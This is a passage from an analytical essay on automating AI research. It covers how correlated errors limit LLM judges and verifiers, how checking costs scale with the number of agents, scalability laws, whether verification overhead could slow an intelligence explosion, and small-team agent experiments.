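independent checkers. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and goes no further. At ρ = 0.3, eight checkers are worth 2.6 and a million are worth 3.3. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses this formula for repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics, and reports that giving each attempt a different strategy did not help. Voting can even do harm. On questions about video scenes in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), the majority of three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for a single ordinary run, because the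 runs tended to misread the same scenes in the same way.

Using models from different companies gives limited help because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could raise that to at most about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error patterns. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

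Better models seem to share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models and found this pattern even between models with different developers and architectures. On one leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.20.

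We can use these figures to estimate roughly how often one judge would catch another's mistake. Two of the leading models would both be wrong on about 5% of questions, compared with 16% for two of the small ones, so agreement between leading models is still better evidence. But when one leading model errs, another makes the same error about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the small models, which implies catch rates of 40% and 53%. The catch rate matters a great deal in the shared-stock model, because if k(1 − c) is above 1, a lower error rate only delays the takeover. These estimates are probably too low for real checking, since the judges answered the question afresh and could not run tests or study a written argument.

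Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. Adding the five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three leading models alone were still more accurate than the mixed group, at 93.3% to 91.5%.

The more serious limit is a blind spot, a kind of error that every copy tends to miss. If a share b of all errors falls in the blind spot, the catch rate cannot exceed 1 − b, however many copies check. Agreement among the copies does not rule out such errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes cases where a model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt.

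Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, proves a version of this ceiling for results that must pass a series of checks. The errors that survive the early checks are mainly those the checker tends to miss, so each further check helps less. In his worked example, half of all answers start out wrong, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and the verdicts correlate at 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the surviving answers are wrong, about twenty times what independent checks would leave. More checks can even raise the share of wrong answers, because real checkers also reject correct work. If some errors are almost certain to pass each check and hardly any correct answers are, a long enough series of checks removes correct answers faster than wrong ones.

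In the shared-stock model with an error rate of 5%, a research community's blind spot must stay below about 25% of errors if each result has three inputs, and below about 7% if each has ten. In Kohli's experiment, each of the nine models was wrong on about 32% of questions, and all nine were wrong on 5.1%, so roughly 16% of a typical model's errors were also made by all the others. A blind spot of that size would be tolerable with three inputs but not with ten. The 16% figure is only a rough guide, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer to questions on which people often disagree.

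The size of the blind spot also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one of the six, all four models made the same modelling assumption and reached the same wrong number. Mixing families may not remove such cases, because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that it lowered the correlation between errors but left the blind spot in place.

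Part of the problem may be that models are poor judges of work they have just produced. Han cites a 2025 test by Tsui in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors on average, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts and found little sign that a fresh copy of a model avoids this problem. A model reviewing in a new session scored only slightly higher than in the session that had produced the work, and the difference could have been chance. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one of those plus a review by another company's model found 56.7%. The second company's model may simply have been a better reviewer, since two of its reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

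### Harmless errors and failed experiments

The shared-stock model assumes that any false input ruins the result that uses it, but many errors do not. A paper may overstate how much a new optimiser helps, and a later project that uses the optimiser may still reach a correct conclusion about training data. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that many large real-world tasks can tolerate a few errors. If only three in ten false inputs spoil the result that uses them, the expression to keep below about 1 becomes 0.3 × k(1 − c). With three inputs, the 60% catch rate that was too low before then keeps the false share at about 3%.

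The model also assumes that a false result stays in the stock once checkers have accepted it. But in experimental work, a false premise often makes a later experiment fail, which can expose the error. If each use of a false result has a 10% chance of exposing it, the result has only a 12% chance of surviving twenty uses, so the most influential errors are the most likely to be found. If new experiments expose half of the false results that pass review, and do so before other agents build on them, a 60% catch rate in review works as well as an 80% catch rate without that later exposure.

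A new experiment can also expose an error in a model's blind spot, because its outcome does not depend on the model's judgment. But it must not repeat the flaw in the original experiment. Rerunning the random-reward experiments on Qwen2.5 with the same leaked problems would only have confirmed the false result. Agents must also trace a failure back to the faulty premise instead of blaming their own code, which is hard if earlier agents kept poor records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

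## Theory: what checking costs do to the returns from more agents

A laboratory can keep its share of false results low by checking enough of them, but agents that are checking results aren't producing new ones. How much this slows research depends less on how much work one check takes than on how that amount changes as the laboratory adds agents. If it stays constant, checking reduces output by a constant fraction, but if it rises, each added agent increases output by less than the one before. If checks need something the laboratory cannot get more of, output stops growing beyond some number of agents.

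### Copies that check at a constant price

Suppose that producing a result costs g, checking it costs v, and copies of the same model do both jobs. Each checked result then costs g + v instead of g, so checking multiplies the laboratory's output by

1 / (1 + v/g)

Output halves if checking a result takes as much work as producing it, and falls to a fifth if checking takes four times as much. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so a million agents lose the same fraction of their output as ten, and doubling the agents still doubles the number of checked results. In Jones's equation, this loss lowers δ and leaves λ and r unchanged.

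Avestimehr and colleagues derive a similar result in *NOVA*, their model of AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and retrain on those that pass. If generating a candidate costs c and checking it costs τ, a budget of B covers B / (c + τ) candidates. As long as repeats within a batch are rare, the expected number of new discoveries is the number of candidates times the chance that a candidate is new and valid, times the chance that the checker accepts a valid one. They conclude that verification throughput is the main limit on discovery when checking costs much more than generating.

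Under a limit of this kind, doubling the budget still doubles the number of discoveries, but making generation more efficient helps little when checking uses most of the budget. If generating a candidate takes 1 unit of the budget and checking it takes 9, generation that used none of the budget would raise the number of discoveries by only 11%.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that when a small separate model checked every step of a coding agent's work, the total cost was 2.1 to 2.3 times the cost without checks. When the agent's own model did the checking, the total was 3.0 to 3.9 times the cost without checks. Part of the increase came from generating candidate steps for the checker to judge. With λ at 0.5, a laboratory whose cost per result tripled would do research about 42% more slowly.

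Checks can recover some of their cost by stopping an agent before it spends time on a mistake. *SWE-VERIFIER* calculates how much they must shorten the agent's work to recover all of it. Checking about 15% of steps required a 22% reduction when the agent checked its own work, and 10% when the checker added no fee of its own. The largest reductions observed were 17% for one model and 19% for another, so occasional checks by a cheap checker could recover their full cost, but self-checks fell slightly short.

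Among people who use AI, the overhead of checking appears to be moderate. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

### Checks that cost more as agents are added

Checking each result can take more work as the number of agents grows if their results have to work together. For example, a change to a model's training code must be compatible with the changes other agents are making at the same time. If a checker tests each change against all the others, the work per check grows in proportion to the number of agents.

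Suppose that checking a result takes as much work as producing one when there are 100 agents, and that the work per check grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power s. The table gives the number of agents that would produce the same output without any checking.

| Agents | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 91 | 9.9 |
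| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 1.0 |

At s = 0.5, output keeps growing, but only about as fast as the square root of the number of agents. At s = 1, it approaches a limit of 100. At s = 2, it peaks at 100 agents and then falls, until 10,000 agents produce no more than one agent would. A team of ten would show little sign of this decline, because at that size the steepest increase in checking effort reduces output the least. A laboratory would learn more by recording how the effort per check changes as the laboratory grows.

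Many checks should not take more work as the number of agents grows. Examining a result and the few results it builds on, for example, takes the same work however many other agents there are. The proofs by Ben-Eliezer, Brandenberger and their colleagues concern local checks like this. The work is more likely to grow for a shared codebase or a training recipe, where one change can alter the effect of another.

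Checks may also need more compute as research advances, regardless of the number of agents. To escape the contamination trap, checkers must let through a smaller fraction of invalid candidates as new discoveries become rarer. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that this fraction falls as a power of the compute used for each check. If doubling the compute halves the fraction, checks need ten times the compute when discoveries become ten times as rare. If doubling the compute cuts the fraction to a quarter, they need only about 3.2 times as much.

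They don't present these power laws as measurements. The direction of the effect still matters, because a checking burden that grows as AI software improves acts like an increase in β. Each further improvement takes more labour, so r falls.

### A fixed number of checks

Some checks need resources that more copies of a model can't supply, such as a human reviewer's time or chips for a large experiment. Suppose a laboratory can do 100 of these checks a day, and each agent produces two results a day that each need one. Fifty agents use up all the checks, and adding another agent only increases the number of unchecked results.

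A quick first screen that forwards one result in ten raises the cap to 500 agents. The benefit depends on which results it discards. Suppose a tenth of all results are good. Without a screen, reviewers making 100 checks a day confirm about 10 good results. With 500 agents producing 1,000 results a day, a perfect screen forwards the 100 good ones, and reviewers confirm them all. If the screen instead forwards 50 good results and 50 bad ones, reviewers confirm 50. If it forwards 100 results at random, they confirm about 10, the same as with 50 agents and no screen.

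There is little evidence yet that AI reviewers can screen research this well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compared AI and human expert reviews of two papers written by agents, and found that the reviews broadly agreed about the papers' limitations. However, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The agents also used the criticism poorly and did not rethink their data or methods in response.

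A laboratory can exceed the cap by leaving results unchecked. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) calls the ratio of checking work to checking capacity "verification pressure". With 200 agents and no screen, the example laboratory has a verification pressure of 4, so reviewers can check only a quarter of the results. If they catch 80% of the errors in what they check, they stop only 20% of all errors, which is too few to keep the false share low.

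Reviewers may also examine every result but do it badly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when the volume of work exceeds reviewers' capacity for long. It cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It also cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two other conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably made up. These figures fit the argument but do not show that overload caused the lapses. The paper proposes limiting how much work enters review, which in a laboratory would mean running fewer agents or making each submit less.

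Delays can grow well before a laboratory reaches the cap. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a human team that handles tasks either by hand or by reviewing an AI draft. Most drafts need only a quick review, but some contain errors that come back to the team later and take a long time to correct. AI can therefore reduce the average human time per task and still make tasks wait longer.

Occasional long corrections can make tasks wait longer for review even when AI shortens the average task. Suppose tasks reach one reviewer at random, one every 100 minutes on average. If each takes 60 minutes by hand, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 45 minutes before the reviewer starts a task. Now suppose AI cuts the time for nine in ten tasks to 20 minutes, but one in ten takes 320 minutes because of rework. The average task takes 50 minutes, but the average wait rises to 106 minutes because many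 tasks get stuck behind a long correction.

The supply of checks could even shrink. In Achim's model of peer review, reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to establish more scientific value. AI assistance helps weaker researchers imitate the ambitious work of stronger ones, which makes it harder for an editor to direct reviewers to the best papers. Reviewers then achieve less per hour and may offer fewer hours. Beyond some point, making research easier to produce no longer increases verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This harm would not occur if the editor could observe quality directly.

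A laboratory can assign people to review instead of depending on volunteers. It would still have trouble sorting its agents' good reports from their bad ones if both looked equally polished.

If computing power for experiments is the scarce resource, better software may raise the cap. A training method that needs half the compute lets the same chips run twice as many tests of a given size. This helps less if a result is convincing only at the scale of the largest models, because laboratories tend to use the saved compute to make those models larger. Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental compute as a possible bottleneck because, if better AI and more experiments are strong complements, improving one without the other achieves less and less.

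### Amdahl's law and the universal scalability law

Computer engineers have studied similar limits for decades. Amdahl's law, on which Newman based his objection, gives the speedup from N workers when a fraction p of the job can run in parallel:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, 20 workers give a speedup of about 10, half the maximum of 20. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents, treating human judgement as the sequential part. If checking is the sequential part, using faster agents or more of them can shorten only the rest of the work.

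Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents, giving each team 20 programming tasks. They varied how many of the tasks depended on others, and assigned the work in advance to keep coordination simple. When about 90% of the work could run in parallel, the typical speedup was 2.2. The maximum under Amdahl's law is 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did not fall significantly below the limit, but teams using either of two other models did. When most tasks depended on one another, adding agents hardly helped.

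An inefficiency that stays constant as the team grows does not lower the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term to the law for how efficiently a system organises its agents. If that efficiency halves, the system needs twice as many agents to reach a given speedup, but the limit with unlimited agents is still a 20-fold speedup.

Gustafson's law predicts a larger speedup because it assumes the job grows with the number of workers. If sequential work takes 5% of the time and the parallel part expands to keep 1,000 workers busy for the rest, they do about 950 times as much work as one worker could in the same time. Research can often grow this way, since a larger laboratory can take on more projects. But the law also assumes that the sequential part does not grow with the job. If every additional project needs another check from the same few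 reviewers, the sequential part does grow, and the speedup is capped again.

Neither law allows for the possibility that adding workers slows the job down. The computer scientist Neil Gunther's universal scalability law does. As stated in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008), N workers have a relative capacity of

N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ stands for contention, the time workers lose waiting for a shared resource, such as a small team of reviewers, and κ stands for the time they spend keeping everyone's information consistent. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) explains that this second kind of time grows with the square of the number of workers, as it would if every agent reconciled its work with every other agent's. The formula reduces to Amdahl's law when κ is zero, but for any κ above zero, capacity peaks at roughly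 √((1 − σ)/κ) workers and then declines.

The table sets σ at 5%. A κ of only 0.0001 has almost no effect on ten agents.

| Agents | Amdahl's law (κ = 0) | Universal scalability law (κ = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 |

Capacity peaks at about 97 agents. A thousand agents achieve slightly less than ten would, and ten thousand achieve less than one.

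*Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) reports a similar turning point in a real system. Performance grew almost in proportion to the number of agents up to 500, with coordination taking less than 10% of computing time. Beyond 500 agents, rounds of consensus took up most of the running time and performance got worse. The success rate fell from 95% with 10 agents to 84% with 1,000. In the worst case, total communication grew with the square of the number of agents (N), but it typically grew only as N log N. At the typical rate, going from a hundred agents to a million would only triple the communication per agent.

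Designers can also reduce κ. In *MACRO-LLM* (2026), each agent in a fleet received a summary of the others' behaviour instead of messages from all of them. The cost per agent stayed between about $17 and $18 per run as the fleet grew from 8 to 32 agents, and coordination did not get worse. Summaries are less promising for checking research, since they can leave out the detail that would reveal a mistake. For example, an average over a hundred experiments may look normal even if one is seriously flawed.

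### Whether checking gets cheaper too

The best-developed argument that checking will fall behind comes from economics. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

(expert's wage × time until the outcome is known) / expert's experience

Computing power does not appear in this second formula. A compiler reveals an error within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, because the verifier is responsible for the outcome throughout. Experience helps an expert foresee the outcome, but experienced experts also earn more, which can cancel the saving.

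A firm can safely automate a task only if automation costs less than human labour and verification costs less than the firm is willing to pay. More computing power makes more tasks cheap enough to automate, but it doesn't make them cheaper to verify. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify. They also expect there to be fewer verifiers, because automating junior work removes the practice through which people become experts.

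They conclude that human capacity for verification strictly caps the value of agents' work, but their production function does not impose a cap by itself. It multiplies the agents' labour by the share of tasks that people can verify. If that share stays constant, ten times as many agents supply ten times as much usable labour. The function then combines this labour with a fixed amount of human judgement, so returns diminish, and total effective labour might rise about threefold, depending on an exponent that they leave open. Getting a cap requires also assuming that the verified share falls as the number of agents grows. They justify this on the grounds that the number of human reviewers cannot grow in step with computing power.

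In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI can also do the checking, and the cost of verification falls with computing power once AI verification becomes cheaper than a human expert. If v and g fall at the same rate, v/g stays constant and the ceiling disappears. But they argue that cheap AI verification can create false confidence, because the checker may share the weaknesses of the agent that did the work. The experiments on correlated errors support this argument, which concerns the quality of checks more than their price. A laboratory with cheap, imperfect AI checkers would have plenty of checks, but its models' shared blind spots would reduce the share of errors those checks catch.

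Ma gives two reasons to doubt that the costs of generating and checking papers will fall together. First, a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, while a better checker must still work through each one. This reason is weaker inside a laboratory, where nobody gains from flooding colleagues with worthless reports and managers can decide how much agents produce. Second, checking a complex claim is harder to divide among many workers than generating plausible ones. This reason is stronger, since a long argument may fail because of how its parts fit together, and separate checkers might each approve their own part and miss the problem.

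Ma also proposes a way to reduce the work of checking. A research paper presents a network of claims, evidence and assumptions as continuous prose, so every reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct the network. If the author recorded the network once, in what Ma calls a blueprint, reviewers could examine one link at a time. Agents could prepare blueprints routinely, and the effort would be most worthwhile for results that many others use.

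In some fields, checking already takes little effort. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which AI models made 2,087 additions to a body of machine-checked work in 37 days, and no incorrect proof entered the record. Automatic tests can also reliably check many improvements to training code, at least at small scale, but no such test exists for a claim that a new method will make future models reason better.

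### Checking and the intelligence explosion

In the standard model, a constant checking overhead cannot stop an intelligence explosion, but one that grows fast enough can. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* for a laboratory that diverts part of its AI labour from making AI more capable to safety, oversight and beneficial applications. They do not extend it to checking research, but the mathematics is the same if agents cannot do new research while checking.

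If the laboratory always diverts the same share θ of its labour, the time until the explosion is multiplied by (1 − θ)^−λ. Li and colleagues illustrate their model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an r of about 1.39 and an explosion after 16.65 months. Diverting half of all labour would postpone it to about 44 months. A λ above 1 is unusually high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. At λ = 0.5, diverting half the labour would make the time until the explosion only 1.4 times as long.

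Now suppose the share left for new research shrinks as capability grows, in proportion to A^−γ. The labour available for research then grows as A^(1−γ) instead of A, and the exponent on A in Jones's equation falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 + λ(1 − γ) − β. It stays above 1 only if

γ < 1 − 1/r

When γ equals 1 − 1/r, growth is exponential instead of explosive, and when γ is larger, it is slower than exponential. The threshold depends on λ and β only through r, so the unusual value of λ does not matter here.

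At Li and colleagues' central values, the threshold is 0.279. A laboratory on that path would divert 47% of its labour when AI was ten times as capable as today and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable. The table gives the same calculation for Tadepalli's estimate of r and for the top of Forethought's range.

| r | Diverted at 10 times today's capability | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
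| 1.07 | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| 1.39 | 47% | 72% | 85% |
| 2 | 68% | 90% | 97% |

If r is slightly above 1, a modest increase in checking is therefore enough to prevent an explosion. If r is 2, almost all labour would have to go into checking.

A laboratory that spends 47% of its labour on checking uses about 0.9 times as much labour to check a result as to produce it, and one that spends 85% uses almost six times as much. Some coding agents already spend two or three times as much on checks as on the work itself when they check every step. Checking could prevent an explosion if this ratio keeps rising as AI improves, but a constant overhead, even a high one, would only delay it.

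The same threshold applies when the labour needed per check grows with the number of agents. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of agents grows in proportion to software efficiency. Once checking takes up most of the labour, γ therefore equals s, the exponent relating labour per check to the number of agents. At r = 1.39, growth would be exponential instead of explosive if the labour per check rose by 90% with every tenfold increase in agents. At r = 1.07, a 16% rise would be enough. If the number of checks has a fixed limit, usable research labour does not grow at all, so γ is 1 and growth is slower than exponential for any finite r.

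More capable agents could instead reduce the overhead, because they may make fewer mistakes, write clearer records and design tests that take less work. A laboratory can also check less, and has good reason to when another check would take more labour than it saves. It would spend 85% of its labour on checking only if checking less were worse, and in that case unchecked errors would have slowed research anyway.

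Checking can also slow an explosion because it takes time. A test of fixed length sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If laboratories had to test each improvement for three months before their research agents could use it, progress in Li and colleagues' model could no longer become infinite in finite time. With r at 1.39, however, capability would still grow faster than exponentially, with its logarithm doubling about every 6.4 months. Adding checkers would not shorten a test that had to run for the full three months.

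Diverting even a very large share of labour would not guarantee adequate checking. Li and colleagues give an example in which the diverted share approaches 100% and capability grows only exponentially, yet the ability to oversee AI falls ever further behind capability. In their example, oversight research becomes harder too quickly for the extra labour to keep up.

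## Controlled experiments with small teams of agents

Experiments with small teams can show whether agents make more mistakes, or catch fewer of them, when three or four work together instead of one working alone. Researchers can run the same task many times, vary the number of agents and how they work together, and compare the answers with known solutions. They can rarely do this with real research, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

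### One budget, five ways to organise agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team.

- Independent agents worked alone, and the system combined their answers at the end.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gave work to three agents and reviewed what they sent back, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debated for three rounds and then voted.
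- A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let agents exchange some messages directly.

The first version of the study tested these five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, making 180 configurations. The benchmarks were questions for a junior financial analyst, searches across many web pages, office tasks that need software tools, and crafting items in Minecraft. A later version added two benchmarks, one on fixing bugs in real software and one on command-line tasks, bringing the total to 260 configurations. All configurations had the same tools, prompts and total budget of about 4,800 tokens per attempt, so a team of three agents had to split the number of tokens that a single agent received.

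The table gives success rates on the original benchmarks. For independent agents, the first three rates are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web search | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
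| Minecraft planning | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent can study a company's revenue while others look at its costs and its competitors. On Minecraft planning, independent agents did 70% worse than a single agent, and even the best teams did 39% worse. Each crafting step changes the inventory that later steps depend on, so the work is hard to divide. Across the four benchmarks, teams did 3.5% worse on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 18.6% worse to 25.7% better.

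Splitting the token budget probably caused much of the loss on planning. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, while a hybrid team took 44.3. Both had the same number of tokens, so the single agent had about 670 per turn and the hybrid team about 110. Kim and colleagues think that keeping track of the game used up most of a team's tokens before its members could exchange anything useful. If so, the 70% loss reflects sequential work and small token budgets more than it reflects errors that spread.

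A laboratory could avoid such a loss by giving each sequential task to one agent instead of a team and running many of those tasks at the same time. This requires enough separate tasks to occupy the agents.

Teams help less when a single agent already does well, and this result held up best under the study's statistical checks. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents helped little or made things worse. The two later benchmarks fitted this pattern in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, although each combination had only 20 tasks and an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

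The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a team can add at most ten percentage points when a single agent already succeeds 90% of the time. The pattern also matters less to a laboratory than to a company that runs the same tasks every day, because researchers move on to problems that a single agent rarely solves as models improve. The threshold gives no reason to expect a team to do worse on those problems.

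### What the 17-fold figure measures

The study is best known for its abstract's claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits the amplification to 4.4 times. If this meant that three unsupervised agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as one, it would seriously weaken the case for massively parallel research.

The 17.2-fold figure cannot mean that teams failed on 17.2 times as many tasks as single agents. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed on every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures. A 17.2-fold increase is possible only if single agents fail on less than 6% of tasks.

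The misreading was easy to make because the first version of the paper defined error amplification as a team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. The April 2026 version separates two measures. One is the 17.2 figure, which Kim and colleagues estimated from execution traces, the logs of what agents wrote and did on the way to an answer. The other is the amplification of failures on whole tasks, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. This second estimate can be checked against the success rates reported in the paper.

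| Organisation | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Amplification estimated from traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Only independent agents fall in the range of 1.1 to 1.3. The other teams failed about as often as a single agent. Decentralised teams have a much higher estimate from traces than centralised ones but failed slightly less often, so the trace estimates don't rank the teams correctly by their results. A trace can contain many mistakes that never reach the final answer, for example because the other agents outvote the one that made them. The 46.6% for single agents matches the average over the four original benchmarks, so these ratios probably leave out the two coding benchmarks.

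The figure of 1.18 is also an average over tasks with very different results. Independent agents had 1.9 times as many failures as a single agent on Minecraft planning, but only 0.7 times as many on financial analysis, where nobody checked their work either. The effect also varies between models. When Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on web search, independent teams of GPT-5.2 failed more often than a single copy, as expected, but independent teams of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash failed slightly less often.

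The error amplification figure also does little to predict performance. In the regression on all 260 configurations, its term was far from significant (p = 0.658). The paper's first version had reported that errors do more damage on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but this effect was no longer significant when the data included all six benchmarks (p = 0.332). Amplification still seemed to do more harm on tasks where a single agent does well (p = 0.022), but not significantly so after a correction for testing 19 effects at once. The regression could hardly have settled whether errors matter, because Kim and colleagues gave each organisation one value for error amplification and used it for every model and benchmark. The analysis therefore cannot easily separate the effect of errors from other differences between organisations, such as whether a team debates or is centralised.

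At least one paper nevertheless credits the number to the wrong study. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, which proposes a system that checks agents' actions before carrying them out, He and Yu (2026) write that uncoordinated agents can amplify errors by up to 17 times, and centralised designs by about 4.4 times. They attribute both figures to a catalogue of failure types by Cemri and colleagues, and their next paragraph cites the Google research only for its gains and losses in performance. A reader who followed the reference would miss the later distinction between traces and tasks.

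Kim and colleagues also measured factual errors, which were 4.6% more common among independent agents than in single-agent runs. In teams that communicated, they were 22.7% less common on average, and 31.4% less common in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare. So checking by other agents removed less than a quarter of the errors on average, far below the catch rate of about 75% needed in the shared-stock model when each result has three inputs.

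That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Every token they spent on checking reduced the number left for the work, and the 22.7% is a net figure that includes any new mistakes they introduced while communicating. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Orchestrators caught some kinds of error more easily than others. With an orchestrator, agents lost track of previously established facts at a rate of 8.3%, compared with a baseline of 15.8–25.2%. The rate of accumulated numerical errors fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. An orchestrator can notice a missing fact by comparing reports, but it may have to redo a calculation to find a small error. Hybrid teams had a higher rate of numerical errors than the baseline, at 26.4%. In 12.4% of cases, they also misread messages, disagreed about who was doing what, or had different understandings of the situation.

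Mixing different models did not clearly improve checking. Among 13 mixed teams doing web searches, the centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while the decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. Most mixtures included a weaker model, so it is hard to tell whether diversity itself helped. But the worst result came from two strong models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing copies of GPT-5. That team was right 17% of the time, 20 points below a team made up only of the stronger model.

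### Small teams on a fixed budget

Most of Kim and colleagues' teams had three or four agents, far too few to reveal a modest fall in λ or a ceiling that only much larger teams would reach.

An exploratory test ran two models in teams of up to nine agents. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams did best at a smaller size, and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents. These are the best sizes for a team working on one web search, and a laboratory can run any number of such teams.

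The fixed compute budget makes the experiment even less informative about takeoff. When a laboratory goes from one copy to four, it uses four times the compute, and each copy can think as long as before. In the experiment, each agent in a team of four had about a quarter of the original budget. The experiment therefore tests whether to divide a given amount of compute among several agents, but forecasters need to know how much more a laboratory achieves when it adds compute by running more agents.

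A team that only matches a single agent at equal compute can still speed up research if it finishes sooner. Independent teams took 11.4 turns in total, or about four per agent, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Their agents could work simultaneously and finish in roughly half as many turns as a single agent, but they failed more often. Centralised teams matched a single agent's success rate but saved no time, because they took 27.7 turns, or about nine for each of the three agents below the orchestrator.

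Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the total number of turns, which rose with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents. Extrapolated to ten agents, the curve gives 157 turns, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn under the original budget. They conclude that there is a hard limit beyond three or four agents, but that limit comes from dividing a fixed token budget among more turns.

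A laboratory that adds compute would avoid that limit, but the number of turns per agent might still grow. If it kept rising at this rate and the extra turns achieved nothing, ten times as many agents would do only about 1.9 times as much work. There is little reason to trust the curve that far, because it is based on averages over a few small teams that differ in organisation as well as size. A team of three agents who all talk to each other is also a poor guide to a laboratory with managers and separate projects.

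Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams, of up to 32 agents, and let total compute rise. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The teams, all running Moonshot's Kimi K2, built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to around eight agents, then rose, while total token use rose throughout.

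Tokens per agent is an odd measure of efficiency, so this does not show that the best team has eight members. When more agents share a fixed job, each has less to do, so the average falls even if the extra agents contribute nothing. Suppose the job itself takes 64 units of tokens and coordination adds one unit for every pair of sender and receiver, counting each agent's notes to itself. Tokens per agent are then lowest with eight agents. But eight agents use about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, and 32 agents use about 17 times as many. Whether the team of eight is worth the extra tokens depends on how much sooner it finishes and how good the application is.

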